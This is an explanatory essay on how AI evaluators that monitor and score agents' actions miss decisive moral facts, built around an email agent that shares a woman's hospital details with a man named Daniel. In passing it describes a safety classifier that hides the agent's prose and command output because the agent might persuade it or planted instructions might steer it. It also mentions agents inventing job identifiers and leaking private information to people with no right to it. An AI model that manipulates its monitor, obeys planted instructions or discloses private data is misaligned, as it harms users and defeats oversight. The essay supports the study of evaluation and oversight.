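# Moral judgments that depend on context an AI evaluator cannot see

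## What an evaluator of AI agents sees, and what it does not

An AI agent is a software system, usually with a language model at its core, that takes actions for someone, such as sending messages, moving money, or changing files. Agents act too often for people to check every step, so developers increasingly hand the checking to a second AI system, called an evaluator. The evaluator reads an account of what the agent did and returns a verdict on whether the action was acceptable or wrong. The record is everything the evaluator receives about the case, from the user's request to the rules it should apply.

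Whether an action is right or wrong often depends on facts outside the record. People who judge one another's conduct rely on much background knowledge, such as two people's relationship or what someone meant or agreed to. An evaluator may have none of it. A decisive fact is one that would change the evaluator's verdict if the evaluator knew it. Without that fact, the evaluator may approve a wrong action (a false clearance) or mark an acceptable action as wrong (a false condemnation).

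You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the standard arrangement as a formula:

ŷ = J(x, C)

The evaluator is a model J that takes the thing under evaluation, x (for an agent, the log of its steps), and whatever context the developer supplies, C, and returns a verdict, ŷ. Together, x and C form the record. The verdict depends only on the record and what J learned in training, though some newer evaluators can fetch more evidence.

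Developers use an evaluator's verdicts to stop actions before they happen and to score tests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that in Claude Code, the company's AI programming agent, a classifier reads potentially damaging commands before they run and blocks those that go beyond what the user authorised. Several plans now have this switched on by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. To test its models, Anthropic has assessed every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 with a tool named Petri, in which one model simulates scenarios for the model under test and another scores the transcripts for misbehaviour.

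Verdicts also serve as rewards in training. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) had an agent attempt each task four times, and a language model compared the attempts two at a time and picked the safer and more appropriate one. Each attempt earned one point for a win and half a point for a tie, for a total between zero and three, and training pushed the agent towards the kind of attempt that scored well. Mistakes do more harm here than elsewhere, because a mistaken reward, given often enough, teaches the agent a habit, whereas a mistaken block holds up only one email.

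### An email to Daniel

Suppose an agent that manages a woman's email writes to a man named Daniel and tells him the date of her hospital appointment and the reason for it. An evaluator has to judge whether the message was acceptable, and it receives the text of the message, the name Daniel, and the woman's standing instruction to keep on top of the inbox.

Sending Daniel the whole message is probably acceptable if he is her husband, but probably not if he is her manager. A manager may need to know that she will be away on Thursday, but hardly needs to know what the hospital is looking for. Either man could properly receive the date, so the relationship only affects whether to include the reason.

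The best-known explanation for this is contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. *Say Something Else* (2026) summarises it as the view that privacy depends on whether information flows appropriately within a social context, not on secrecy or control. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) lists what one has to know about a flow: the type of information, the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which the information moves. A flow violates privacy when it departs from the settled norms of the context in which the person shared the information. The record in Daniel's case identifies the type of information, the sender and the person concerned, but it gives only a first name for the recipient and does not include the terms.

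*When Disability Disclosure Travels* cites a survey of 300 ChatGPT users by Tran and colleagues, in which safeguards such as anonymisation affected judgments of appropriateness more than the recipient's trustworthiness did. The woman gave the agent access to her hospital letters, but *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) points out that an agent's access to information does not justify every later use of it. Its example is a postal address, which is appropriate for arranging a delivery but not in a product-support request.

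The verdict also depends on custom. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of agents that operate a user's apps, includes an instruction telling agents how to fit a message to its reader. It tells them to keep a thread with a manager professional and minimal, and a family thread informal but free of medical detail. These are sensible defaults for some people, but in other families a relative who learned of a hospital visit a week late would take offence, and in some small workplaces everybody knows about everybody's operations. The evaluator does not know whether such news normally circulates in the woman's community.

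Whether the message is acceptable also depends on what she wanted. She may have told the agent the night before to let Daniel know about the appointment and what it was for, which would make the message fine even if he is her manager. But if she told it to keep the matter quiet, the message is wrong even if he is her husband. The agent's reason for writing also matters, though more for judging the agent than for judging the harm done. It may have written because Daniel had offered to drive her to the hospital and needed the details, or because it obeyed an instruction, planted in a stranger's email, to pass on her medical news, and the message would be worded the same either way.

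Some evidence suggests that the evaluator should not assume the agent checked whether Daniel was entitled to know. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, simulated conversations between two language models, one of which held private information that the other was trying to get. The models shared it with rightful recipients who needed it, but also with people who had no right to it.

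### Two cases with one record

Two cases can have records that match word for word, even though Daniel is the husband in one and the manager in the other. An evaluator that relies on the record has no basis for treating the cases differently, however carefully it reads. It will commit a false clearance in the manager's case if it passes both messages, or a false condemnation in the husband's case if it condemns both.

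*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured this effect on a simulated customer-support desk, where an agent had to confirm that an order was eligible for a refund before paying it. Mohammadi copied correct runs and planted one fault in each copy, 300 in all. In 200 of them, the final reply to the customer was unchanged. For instance, the agent might refund the right amount without checking eligibility. A mid-sized language model that read only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type.

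The model flagged the matching correct runs exactly as often as the faulty ones, so those figures do not reflect any detection of faults. In all 151 pairs that Mohammadi could compare, it gave both runs the same verdict, with the same stated confidence and the same explanation. When the same model received every step and an instruction to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of 100 correct runs.

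That result is encouraging for support desks, where a developer can simply log the missing step, but the woman's relationship with Daniel may not be in any log.

### Three sources of doubt

So far, the doubt about the email has come from a missing fact. It goes away if the evaluator learns that Daniel is her husband and that nothing else about the case is unusual. Two other kinds of doubt look much the same from outside, but more information about the case does not remove them.

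People may disagree even when they know every fact. Suppose everyone knows that Daniel is the woman's manager, that her colleagues talk freely about their health, and that she told the agent to keep work posted about absences without considering whether this included the reasons. One reader may think the instruction covers the message, while another thinks the agent needs her explicit consent to share medical details. One person can also know all the facts and still be unsure what is right. The book *Moral Uncertainty* gives the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows exactly what the money would do, but she may not know whether she is obliged to give it, because she does not know how much she owes to distant strangers.

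An evaluator may also reason badly about facts it has, as both models did in Mohammadi's experiment. The smaller model received every step of every run and wrongly flagged all 100 correct runs. The larger model did far better, but it had trouble with faults in which the agent added an invented promise to its reply, even though the record contained everything it needed. It flagged one of the four invented promises every time, but caught only one of the 42 faults involving the other three.

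Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, make very similar distinctions for people who label data, based on 132 publications and ten interviews. They use "impossibility" when the data hold too little information to settle the label, "subjectivity" when the label depends on the annotator's values or beliefs, "error" when the annotator did not follow the instructions, and "ambiguity" when the instructions are not detailed enough. Their fifth source, the annotator's identity, is less relevant here. The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Harvey and colleagues suggest reworking the data or filtering out the items for impossibility, improving the instructions or the set of labels for subjectivity, and retraining or replacing annotators for error.

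Mixing these up causes problems. Harvey and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues of managers who treated low agreement among annotators as error and refused to pay many of them, when disagreement on that scale more likely meant that the items were ambiguous or impossible. The corresponding mistake with an evaluator is to keep retraining it on cases like Daniel's. Training can improve its guess about what men in Daniel's position usually are to the women who contact them, but cannot establish who this Daniel is.

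It can be hard to tell whether annotators disagree because their values differ or because they lack information. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a post that contains a reclaimed slur. Annotators who disagree over whether it is hate speech may seem to have different values when they actually don't know who wrote it. An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake and blame missing information for a difference in values, since missing information is not always the main problem. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) summarises work by Sandri and colleagues, who divided disagreement over offensive language into sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and found that subjectivity dominated.

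Custom involves both a question of fact and a question of judgment. Somebody could find out whether people in the woman's community normally share hospital news. But even people who know the custom well will disagree about whether it should count for much if she herself is a private person.

### The facts, or what the agent could know

Suppose the agent did check. It looked Daniel up in her contacts, found him listed as "husband", and sent the message. But the entry was three years old, and she and Daniel have since divorced. Did the agent act wrongly?

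Derek Parfit's draft paper *What We Together Do* (1988) distinguishes two senses in which an act can be right. An act is objectively right if it is what the person ought to do knowing all the morally relevant facts, and subjectively right if it is what they ought to do given what they have reason to believe. If someone has every reason to think an act will save a life, but it kills someone, the act is subjectively right and objectively wrong.

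"Subjective" is a slightly misleading word here, because Parfit meant what the person ought to believe, not what they do believe. Parfit's later book *On What Matters* uses clearer terms, in which an act can be wrong relative to the facts, the agent's beliefs, or the available evidence. Jonathan Dancy and Daniel Muñoz discuss these terms in *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* (The Philosophers' Magazine, 2014).

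The message to the former husband was wrong relative to the facts, but it was acceptable relative to the evidence, provided the agent had no sign that the card was out of date. If the inbox had also held six months of letters from a divorce lawyer, the agent might still have believed the card, but it should not have, and the message would have been wrong relative to the evidence too. An action can also be wrong relative to the evidence but not the facts. For example, an agent finds a card that says "manager" and sends him a woman's medical details anyway. She happens to have married her manager last spring and tells him everything, so the message does no harm, but the agent still acted badly given the evidence it had.

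Acting well on the evidence does not always mean doing whatever is most likely to be objectively right. The standard example comes from Jackson (1991), *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and three drugs to choose from. Drug A will very likely relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

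The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* assigns a value of 100 to a full cure, 90 to relief and −100 to death. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while A has an expected value of 90. Jill should therefore prescribe A, even though she can be certain that it is not the objectively best choice.

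An agent that does not know who Daniel is can choose something like drug A by writing that she is busy on Thursday and leaving the rest to her. If Daniel is her husband, sending the full news would have been better. An evaluator that knows about the marriage and judges by the facts alone might mark the agent down, even though the message was the right one to send given the agent's evidence.

Philosophers disagree about whether the primary standard should be the facts, the agent's beliefs or the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* list defenders of each, with Jackson rejecting the facts as the standard without choosing between the other two. There is less doubt about blame, since we would blame Jill for prescribing B even if B happened to be the cure, and Parfit likewise ties blame to subjective wrongness. Someone building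 an evaluator need not settle the wider dispute, but does have to decide whether the evaluator should judge if the woman's privacy suffered, which depends on the facts, or if the agent handled her contacts sensibly, which depends on the agent's evidence.

Dancy and Muñoz argue that no fact has moral force with everything else set aside, which makes it difficult to judge an act "given only" a limited set of facts. For example, whether a promise binds depends on whether the person made it freely, and the absence of coercion is a further relevant fact. If they are right, a verdict based on the record always depends on assumptions about facts outside it. Passing the message to Daniel because a card says "husband" also means assuming that she did not forbid it and that she is not in a marriage where this news would put her in danger.

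To judge an agent by its evidence, an evaluator must know what that evidence was, and the agent has often seen more than the evaluator has. It may have read months of mail and the result of every search. Sometimes developers withhold this material on purpose. Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not see the agent's own prose, because the agent might talk it into a bad decision, or the results of the commands, because they might contain planted instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that if the user never mentioned "job abc123", the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found that job in a query or made it up. An evaluator with this kind of record could see that the agent had opened Daniel's contact card, but not what was on it.

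*Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing evaluators, instead gives the evaluator the information the agent had at each step, including which tools were available, and nothing from later steps. That is close to the right record for judging an agent by its evidence, but it is not enough for judging by the facts, because an evaluator that reads the same old card as the agent will also think Daniel is her husband.

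## Listing the facts a verdict turns on

Before an evaluator can notice that a decisive fact is missing, someone has to work out which facts are decisive. The obvious way to start is to list, for each type of action the agent can perform, the facts that would change the verdict. For an email containing personal news, these include who the recipient is and what the user has said about telling people. For a payment, they include whose money the agent moved and whether the user owed it. For a deleted file, the verdict may depend largely on whether another copy exists.

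Each entry works best as a question whose answers lead to different verdicts. "Who is Daniel?" is too broad, since most facts about Daniel wouldn't change the verdict. "Is Daniel her husband or her manager?" and "Did she tell the agent to keep the appointment quiet?" are better.

Someone who writes this list without consulting other people will mostly write down their own assumptions, and a language model that drafts it may do much the same. The list therefore needs to be tested by showing people the same case with and without each fact and seeing whether their verdicts differ. Psychologists have already run many such comparisons for relationships, custom and intention. Their results suggest which facts to start with, and also that a fact can change how bad an action seems without changing whether it seems wrong.

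### A checklist for messages

For actions that pass on information, the five parameters of contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, are a first draft of the list of facts. In *Position*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) require all five, because an analysis that omits one is inconclusive. They also require people to be described by their roles, as in their example of a patient sending their own medical data to a doctor for a check-up. The recipient can therefore be listed as "husband" or "manager", but not as "Daniel".

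| Parameter | What the record gives | What could flip the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The agent, writing for the woman | Did she let the agent write to people about her health? |
| Recipient | The name "Daniel" | Is he her husband, her manager or someone else? |
| Subject (the person the information is about) | The woman | Does the reason for the appointment also reveal something about a relative, such as an inherited illness? |
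| Type of information | The date and the reason | Is the reason something she treats as private, or has she already told everyone? |
| Terms of transmission | "Keep on top of the inbox" | Did she ask the agent to tell Daniel, or forbid it? Does he need the details to help her? |

The last row is worth checking first, since a clear instruction from her would probably override Daniel's role.

An evaluator with a complete table still needs to know the norm to reach a verdict. In the sequence Shvartzshnaider and Duddu describe, the evaluator identifies the flow and the established norms, checks whether the flow departs from them, and then asks whether the departure might be legitimate anyway. That last question has three levels: who gains and who loses, what happens to values such as fairness, and whether the new flow serves the purposes of the context. The question matters for agents because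 software that reads a patient's letters and writes to her relatives is a new arrangement, and it may be an improvement.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that work on language models skips most of this. They reviewed nine works that apply contextual integrity to chatbots or agents. Eight replaced the theory's idea of privacy with a different one, such as preventing leaks or sharing as little as possible. All nine used a stand-in for norms, such as statutes or survey answers, and none assessed whether the norms were legitimate.

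Their main objection is that the nine works mostly use "context" too narrowly, to mean the setting of one task, such as planning a trip. In Nissenbaum's theory, a context is a whole sphere of social life, such as health care or education, with its own roles, activities, norms and values. In Daniel's case, if the context is "keeping on top of the inbox", telling a manager why an employee will be away looks helpful, because it saves the manager from having to ask. If the context is employment, the evaluator has to consider what employees normally tell managers about their health, and why they hold some of it back.

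The objection also limits what a survey can establish. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu point out that American doctors must report certain diseases to the authorities. Patients may find this inappropriate, but it serves public health, so a majority of labellers could be wrong about a case like that. Anyone building an evaluator will probably have to use labellers anyway, since nobody has a register of norms to consult. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept such shortcuts as long as the builder does not claim to have measured privacy in Nissenbaum's sense. The builder can fairly say that the labels record what a particular group of people found acceptable.

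A list for each type of action also goes against current practice. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, examined 31 papers on protecting private information in users' prompts to language models. More than three quarters proposed a single method for all uses. All 11 publicly available tools they found were for general chatbot use.

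### Relationships

The best evidence on relationships comes from Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*. They first asked 423 Americans, a sample representative of the country by age, race and gender, how far each of 20 common relationships should serve functions such as care, reciprocity, hierarchy and mating. High scores meant that people expected the relationship to serve the function, and negative scores meant that they thought it should not. Romantic partners scored 92 for care, while a boss and an employee scored 8 for care and 85 for hierarchy.

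Earp and colleagues then recruited 1,320 other Americans and assigned each one of ten relationships. These participants rated how wrong 12 everyday actions would be in that relationship, such as walking away from someone who is crying or refusing a boss's reasonable order. The first group's expectations predicted the second group's judgments. A model that combined those expectations with other predictors explained 63% of the variance in average wrongness ratings. A model with the expectations alone explained 30%, and one that used only how likely people thought the action was explained 8%.

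Asking only how close two people are would not be enough. Earp and colleagues tested this by having 85 more participants rate the closeness and interdependence of each relationship. Neither rating predicted the wrongness judgments, nor did genetic relatedness. An evaluator that knows only that Daniel and the woman are "close" still needs to know what their relationship is, because a close friend, a brother and a husband have different rights to be told her news.

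The *Author Correction* (2024) by Earp and colleagues fixes a long list of reporting errors, one of which had reversed the meaning of a sentence. In the corrected version, people judged actions more harshly when the actions weakened several functions at once, not when they directly weakened one. Earp and colleagues state that none of the errors alters their conclusions. Other limits of the study matter more for an evaluator. Expectations about reciprocity did not predict judgments of reciprocity violations, possibly because friends and business partners mean different things by reciprocity. All the participants were American, and the researchers did not include confidentiality among the functions they measured.

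Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?*, extended the question to China and asked participants to imagine being the person wronged. In their first study, 454 Chinese adults imagined, for example, doing 80% of a job and receiving only half the pay from a parent, a superior, a colleague or a salesperson. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 was very immoral, the average rating was 4.86 for parents and 5.50 for salespeople, the only two relationships that differed significantly.

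Their second study, with 236 students, suggests that the effect of a relationship on moral judgment depends on the type of action. Students judged unfairness more harshly from a salesperson (5.29) than from a parent (4.76), but disloyalty more harshly from a parent (5.36) than from a salesperson (4.83). So the list has to pair relationships with types of action rather than treat "family member" as a general excuse.

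In their third study, Ding and colleagues compared 301 Chinese and 273 American participants. The Chinese participants were stricter about superiors, colleagues and salespeople, and the Americans were stricter about parents. Two problems weaken this evidence. The Americans were on average 16 years older, so age may explain some of the difference. The paper also reports the same confidence interval for a comparison in the second study, which used a 7-point scale, and one in the third, which used a 100-point scale, so at least one of the intervals is probably wrong.

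Most of these effects are changes in severity. An evaluator that can only return "acceptable" or "wrong" would give the same verdict at 4.86 as at 5.50, unless its threshold fell between them. A relationship is decisive only for actions where it changes people's judgment from "acceptable" to "wrong" or the reverse. Average ratings don't show which actions those are, so identifying them requires checking each action individually.

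### Custom

Customs differ on what people may expect from one another. Earp and colleagues mention an earlier study in which American wives felt that a husband should care more for his wife than for his mother, while Egyptian wives felt the reverse. An evaluator that has learned what a husband is entitled to know in one country may be wrong about what a husband or mother-in-law is entitled to know in another.

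It is harder to tell how far local acceptance changes a verdict. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) tested this indirectly. The researchers read seven short stories to 237 adults in five small-scale societies, a Ukrainian village and urban California. The stories described clear wrongs, including a theft, a rape, a man beating his wife and a man spreading a false rumour about a rival. Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from extremely bad to extremely good, then rated it again imagining that a local authority figure had called it "not bad", that it had happened long ago, or that it had happened far away in another society.

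Distance in time and in place made the acts seem less bad in all seven societies. Approval by an authority, the closest of the three factors to local custom, did so in four. In the other three societies, its effect was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

Piazza and Sousa replied that the data support the opposite view, that people consider an unjust act wrong everywhere. Only a minority of participants had softened their judgment at all, let alone reversed it. Piazza and Sousa also thought a graded scale was the wrong instrument, since an act is either wrong or not.

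Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016), in *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, replied that they had predicted only milder condemnation, not reversals. Participants who softened their judgment outnumbered those who hardened it by more than four to one when an authority approved, more than nine to one when the act was long ago, and more than eleven to one when it was far away. When they reduced the scale to bad or not bad, as the critics wanted, the effect remained in six of the seven societies. By contrast, *Folk Moral Objectivism* reports that people mostly treated unjust harm as objectively wrong, and wrong everywhere, but did so much less when the harm was not unjust.

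For the purpose of making a list, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Fessler and colleagues are right that local approval tends to soften condemnation. But the list is of facts that reverse a verdict, so the critics' count of reversals is the relevant one. Most people do not come to think a theft acceptable because a local leader doesn't mind it. An evaluator can therefore judge serious and obvious wrongs without knowing much about local custom, and it should give little credit to an agent that defends a theft by saying everybody there does it.

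This does not settle the case of the woman's email, because Fessler and colleagues deliberately chose acts that people everywhere would call bad. Sharing hospital news is different because, if contextual integrity is correct, whether the message wrongs her at all depends partly on what people in her position normally share. Custom may well change the verdict, so it is worth keeping on the list for messages and testing there.

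### Intention

"Intention" covers two separate entries. One is what the woman wanted or allowed, which belongs under the terms of transmission. The other is why the agent acted. The psychological research is about the agent's reasons, but it studies only human wrongdoers, so it leaves open whether people apply the same standards to software.

In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) presented stories to people in ten societies, eight small-scale and two Western, with 322 participants in total. In one story, a man takes someone else's bag from a market, either on purpose or because he mistakes it for his own. Other stories involved hitting a person, poisoning a well and breaking a food taboo. Some versions left out the intention and gave the man a motive for or against the act.

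Across all the societies, a deliberate or motivated act had five times the odds of being judged one point more severely on the five-point scale. The odds rose by a factor of 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning the well, but only about 1.5 for breaking the food taboo, an increase that was not quite statistically significant. Intention mattered most in Los Angeles and in the Ukrainian village of Storozhnitsa, and it had no significant overall effect among the Himba or on the Fijian island of Yasawa.

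Barrett and colleagues also tested excuses for hitting someone. Self-defence and necessity (such as having to get past a man to reach a bucket and put out a fire) were strong excuses almost everywhere, including on Yasawa. An honest mistake about the facts was a strong excuse in Los Angeles but no excuse in some other places. Sincerely holding different moral beliefs did not excuse the attacker anywhere.

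Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, argue that people everywhere consider mental states for some moral judgments and ignore them for others, and that most of the variation lies between situations within a society rather than between cultures. In Madagascar, for instance, people believe that incest brings disaster on the community whether or not the couple knew they were related. Yet Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that people there understand the role of intention when they reason about other wrongs. If someone kills a neighbour's chicken by accident, an apology and compensation are enough, while a deliberate killing leads to a village assembly. Americans also tend to ignore intention in some cases, such as when they judge someone who broke a speed limit.

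The statistics support Barrett and Saxe less clearly than these examples do. In the 2016 data, the effect of intention varied about as much between societies as between stories. Barrett and Saxe point to a larger figure for how differently the societies rated the four stories, but that figure measures how severely the stories were rated overall, not how much intention mattered in each. The safest reading is that the type of action and the place both matter, and that a builder cannot use one weight for intention everywhere.

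Their account of when intention matters is more useful for an evaluator. People care less about intention when an action is inherently dangerous, and ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who had a duty to find out. An agent that deletes a database without checking for a backup fits both descriptions. The importance of intention also depends on what the judgment is for. American courts can award compensation to a victim without finding that anyone meant harm, but they reserve punitive damages for conduct such as reckless indifference. Much like a court awarding compensation, an evaluator deciding whether to recall an email may not need to know why the agent sent it. The agent's reason matters much more if the verdict will serve as a reward in training.

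### Checking the list on people

Paired labelling is the direct way to find out whether a fact is decisive. One group of people judges a set of cases with the fact, another judges the same cases without it, and the difference between their verdicts is the effect of the fact. The groups must not overlap, because a person who has read that Daniel is the manager cannot then judge the email as if they didn't know.

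Researchers developed this method on a simpler problem, the detection of abusive comments online. The post "Keep the hell out" looks hostile unless the reader knows that it answers a question about a film's title. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) had two separate groups label 250 random comments from Wikipedia discussion pages as toxic or not. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. The groups' verdicts differed on 13 comments (5.2%). The group that saw the context labeled nine of these toxic and the other four not toxic.

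Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, repeated the comparison on 10,000 posts from another source. They gave each post a score, the share of labellers who found it toxic, and subtracted one score from the other:

δ(p) = s_without(p) − s_with(p)

Here p is a post, and δ is positive if the previous post made p look less toxic. The toxicity score fell in context for 24.3% of posts, rose for 9.6% and stayed the same for the rest. When the researchers reduced the scores to yes or no, context changed 5.3% of the verdicts, almost the same share as in 2020.

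Context made comments look worse on balance in the 2020 study and better in the 2021 study, although Xenos and colleagues describe their result as consistent with the earlier one. The two studies used comments from different places. The 2021 study also took its labels without context from an older project with ten labellers per post, while its new labels, made with context, came from five. Either difference might explain the change in direction. Whatever the cause, a builder cannot make up for missing context by making an evaluator generally stricter or more lenient, because the right correction may differ between settings.

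Labels can also change for reasons other than the added fact. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021) re-examined about 8,000 tweets that the same pool of labellers had judged twice, three months apart, first without the preceding tweets and then with them. The label changed for 12% of the tweets, usually from toxic to not toxic. One of the researchers read all 1,070 changed cases and decided that context had mattered in only 55% of them. In another 31%, the labellers had made a mistake on one of the two occasions, and in 14% the tweet was unclear either way. This was one person's reading, but it suggests that a raw count of changed labels could overstate the effect of context by almost a factor of two. A simple precaution is to have another group judge the cases without the fact and count how many verdicts differ between the two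 groups that didn't have it.

For Daniel's email, the comparison needs at least three groups. One is told that he is the husband, one that he is the manager, and one nothing about him. Suppose that 90% of the first group judge the message acceptable, 20% of the second and 80% of the third. The 70-point gap between the first two groups reverses the majority verdict, which shows that the relationship is decisive. The third group's answer suggests that people who are told nothing about Daniel tend to assume something harmless. If researchers had compared only the first and third groups, they would have found a 10-point gap and might have dropped the relationship from the list.

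When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed toxicity labellers more of the conversation, the labellers tended to ignore all of it. The researchers went back to showing one previous comment and asked whether it was more or less toxic than the one under review, which forced labellers to read the earlier comment. An evaluator's labellers could similarly answer "Who is Daniel?" before they judge the message.

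Random sampling also wastes labels, because most cases do not depend on the missing fact. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict which posts' scores would change in context. Out of two million posts, the 250 it ranked highest included clearly more context-sensitive posts than 250 chosen at random. A team with a small labeling budget should label cases where a fact on the list is missing and likely to matter.

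In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to evaluating language models' answers. Many questions to chatbots leave out important context. For example, whether coffee is good for you may depend on whether you are pregnant. The researchers examined 3,580 queries from five well-known test sets and classed 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as incomplete, with some queries in more than one class.

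To supply the missing context, the researchers had a language model write follow-up questions, each with several possible answers, and showed the evaluator one set of answers. People who checked the results considered 76% of the questions important and thought 80% of the answer sets would lead to meaningfully different responses. The researchers compared three pairs of models on 1,881 queries, using both human and automated evaluators. With context, agreement between evaluators rose by 3 to 10 percentage points, and in some comparisons the ranking of the two models reversed. Evaluators also paid less attention to style and more to correctness and relevance.

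These evaluators were choosing the better of two answers, not deciding whether anyone had acted wrongly, so the figures may not apply to moral verdicts. The format is still suitable, since a list of decisive facts should contain questions with a short set of possible answers. When the models received no context, their responses tended to suit Western, high-income users who were young or middle-aged. If the answers are left blank, an evaluator that fills in Daniel's circumstances for itself may show the same bias.

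### Whether language models can replace the labellers

Paired labelling by people is slow and expensive. A language model could label both versions of a case for almost nothing, but this would work only if models changed their verdicts in response to the same facts as people do, and the evidence so far is discouraging.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, built a set of moral dilemmas called Contextual MoralChoice. They varied each dilemma in ways that psychologists know to shift human judgment, by changing the consequences, the emotional content or the relationships involved. Nearly all of the 22 models they tested shifted towards breaking the rule at stake in response to these changes. But the variations that affected the models most were different from those that most affected people in a survey. A model that agreed with people about the original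 dilemma did not necessarily agree with them about how much an added fact should matter.

Given that last result, an evaluator that agrees well with human labels on ordinary cases might stop agreeing when the record says "manager" instead of "husband". Sauter and Schirmer were able to make a model more or less sensitive to context by adjusting its internal activations. This could help if a model generally reacts too strongly or too weakly to context, but it would not by itself teach the model which facts to react to.

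Models can also reach similar verdicts to people while attributing different motives, as the title of *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) indicates. The paper uses stories about a Dr Bauer, who learns of something at a hospital and either keeps quiet or tells the compliance department, the authorities or a newspaper. An evaluator that attributes different motives than people do could judge familiar cases correctly but get a case wrong when the verdict depends on the motive.

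*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), another study of whistleblowing, provides a template for testing a particular evaluator. In its scenarios, someone witnesses a crime by a person they know. The researchers vary the severity of the crime and the closeness of the relationship independently, and they distinguish what would be morally right from what people would do and from what the model itself would decide. This distinction matters for Daniel's email too, because most people might well tell a friendly manager why a colleague is in hospital, and a model that has learned this about people could approve the email without assessing whether it was right to send it.

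## Making the evaluator notice that a decisive fact is missing

A list of decisive facts is of little use unless the evaluator notices when the record lacks one of them. Low confidence is an unreliable sign of a missing fact, because a model often fills the gap with a plausible assumption and can then be very confident in its verdict. The simplest check, in which the developer asks the evaluator how confident it is and flags unsure verdicts, can therefore miss these cases.

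### Why low confidence is a poor alarm

Suppose that in nine out of ten emails like the one to Daniel, the recipient is a husband or someone else who is allowed to know the news. An evaluator that has learned this can pass every such email with 90% confidence and be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. But it is just as confident about the manager as about the husbands, so any confidence threshold will either pass all ten emails or stop all ten.

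Low confidence can also reflect a disagreement over values, which no further fact would settle.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found models filling gaps in this way. It tested 20 models from 2024 and 2025 on 20 datasets, one of them on moral dilemmas, with over 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg/kg, with the dog's weight left out. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason at length before answering cut abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where it made their answers more accurate. The reasoning models often invented the missing context, and they gave firm answers even when they had expressed doubt in their written reasoning.

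*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) found that a model's confidence reveals little when evidence conflicts, though it tested fact-checking rather than moral judgment. Models read a claim and a set of evidence, then judged whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted, or was not enough. In one case, a panel of three models rejected the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, with a mean confidence of 0.96, although the evidence included a qualification about lung patients who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel's mean confidence was 0.90 across the 28 cases in which it wrongly picked a side on conflicting evidence, compared with 0.93 when it picked a side correctly. No confidence cutoff that Xu tried removed the mistakes without also removing correct verdicts.

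The probabilities a model assigns to its next words were no better at revealing that a fact was missing. In a run with one open-weight model, Xu found that the probability of the chosen verdict never fell below 0.9999. The model had already settled on an answer in the reasoning it wrote before the verdict. Confidence thresholds can still help a developer decide which cases to pass to a person, but they are a poor way to detect a missing fact.

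### When "not enough information" is an allowed answer

Allowing evaluators a third answer besides "acceptable" and "wrong" helps reduce guessing, but models use it less than they should. Instructions that force a choice between the two may therefore be only one reason evaluators guess.

Xu gave four newer models the same four possible answers. On 35 claims labeled in the dataset as having too little evidence, the models still picked a side in 8.6% to 28.6% of cases, depending on the model. On 150 claims with conflicting evidence, they did so in 21.3% to 48.0%. This difference did not hold on another dataset, where three of the four models picked a side more often when evidence was absent than when it conflicted.

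The claims with too little evidence are closer to Daniel's case, because more information could settle them. Claims with conflicting evidence are more like a case in which the evaluator already knows that Daniel is the manager and that the woman is usually open about her health. Fetching more records may not help there.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. Xu's main prompt included a long explanation of when to answer "conflicting", an instruction not to reduce a mixed case to one side, and three worked examples. When the prompt had only a short description of each answer, the models picked a side on 59% to 64% of the claims with conflicting evidence. The two proprietary models did about as well without the worked examples, as long as the prompt kept the explanation and the instruction. A developer who adds "not enough information" to an evaluator's options should therefore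 define it carefully.

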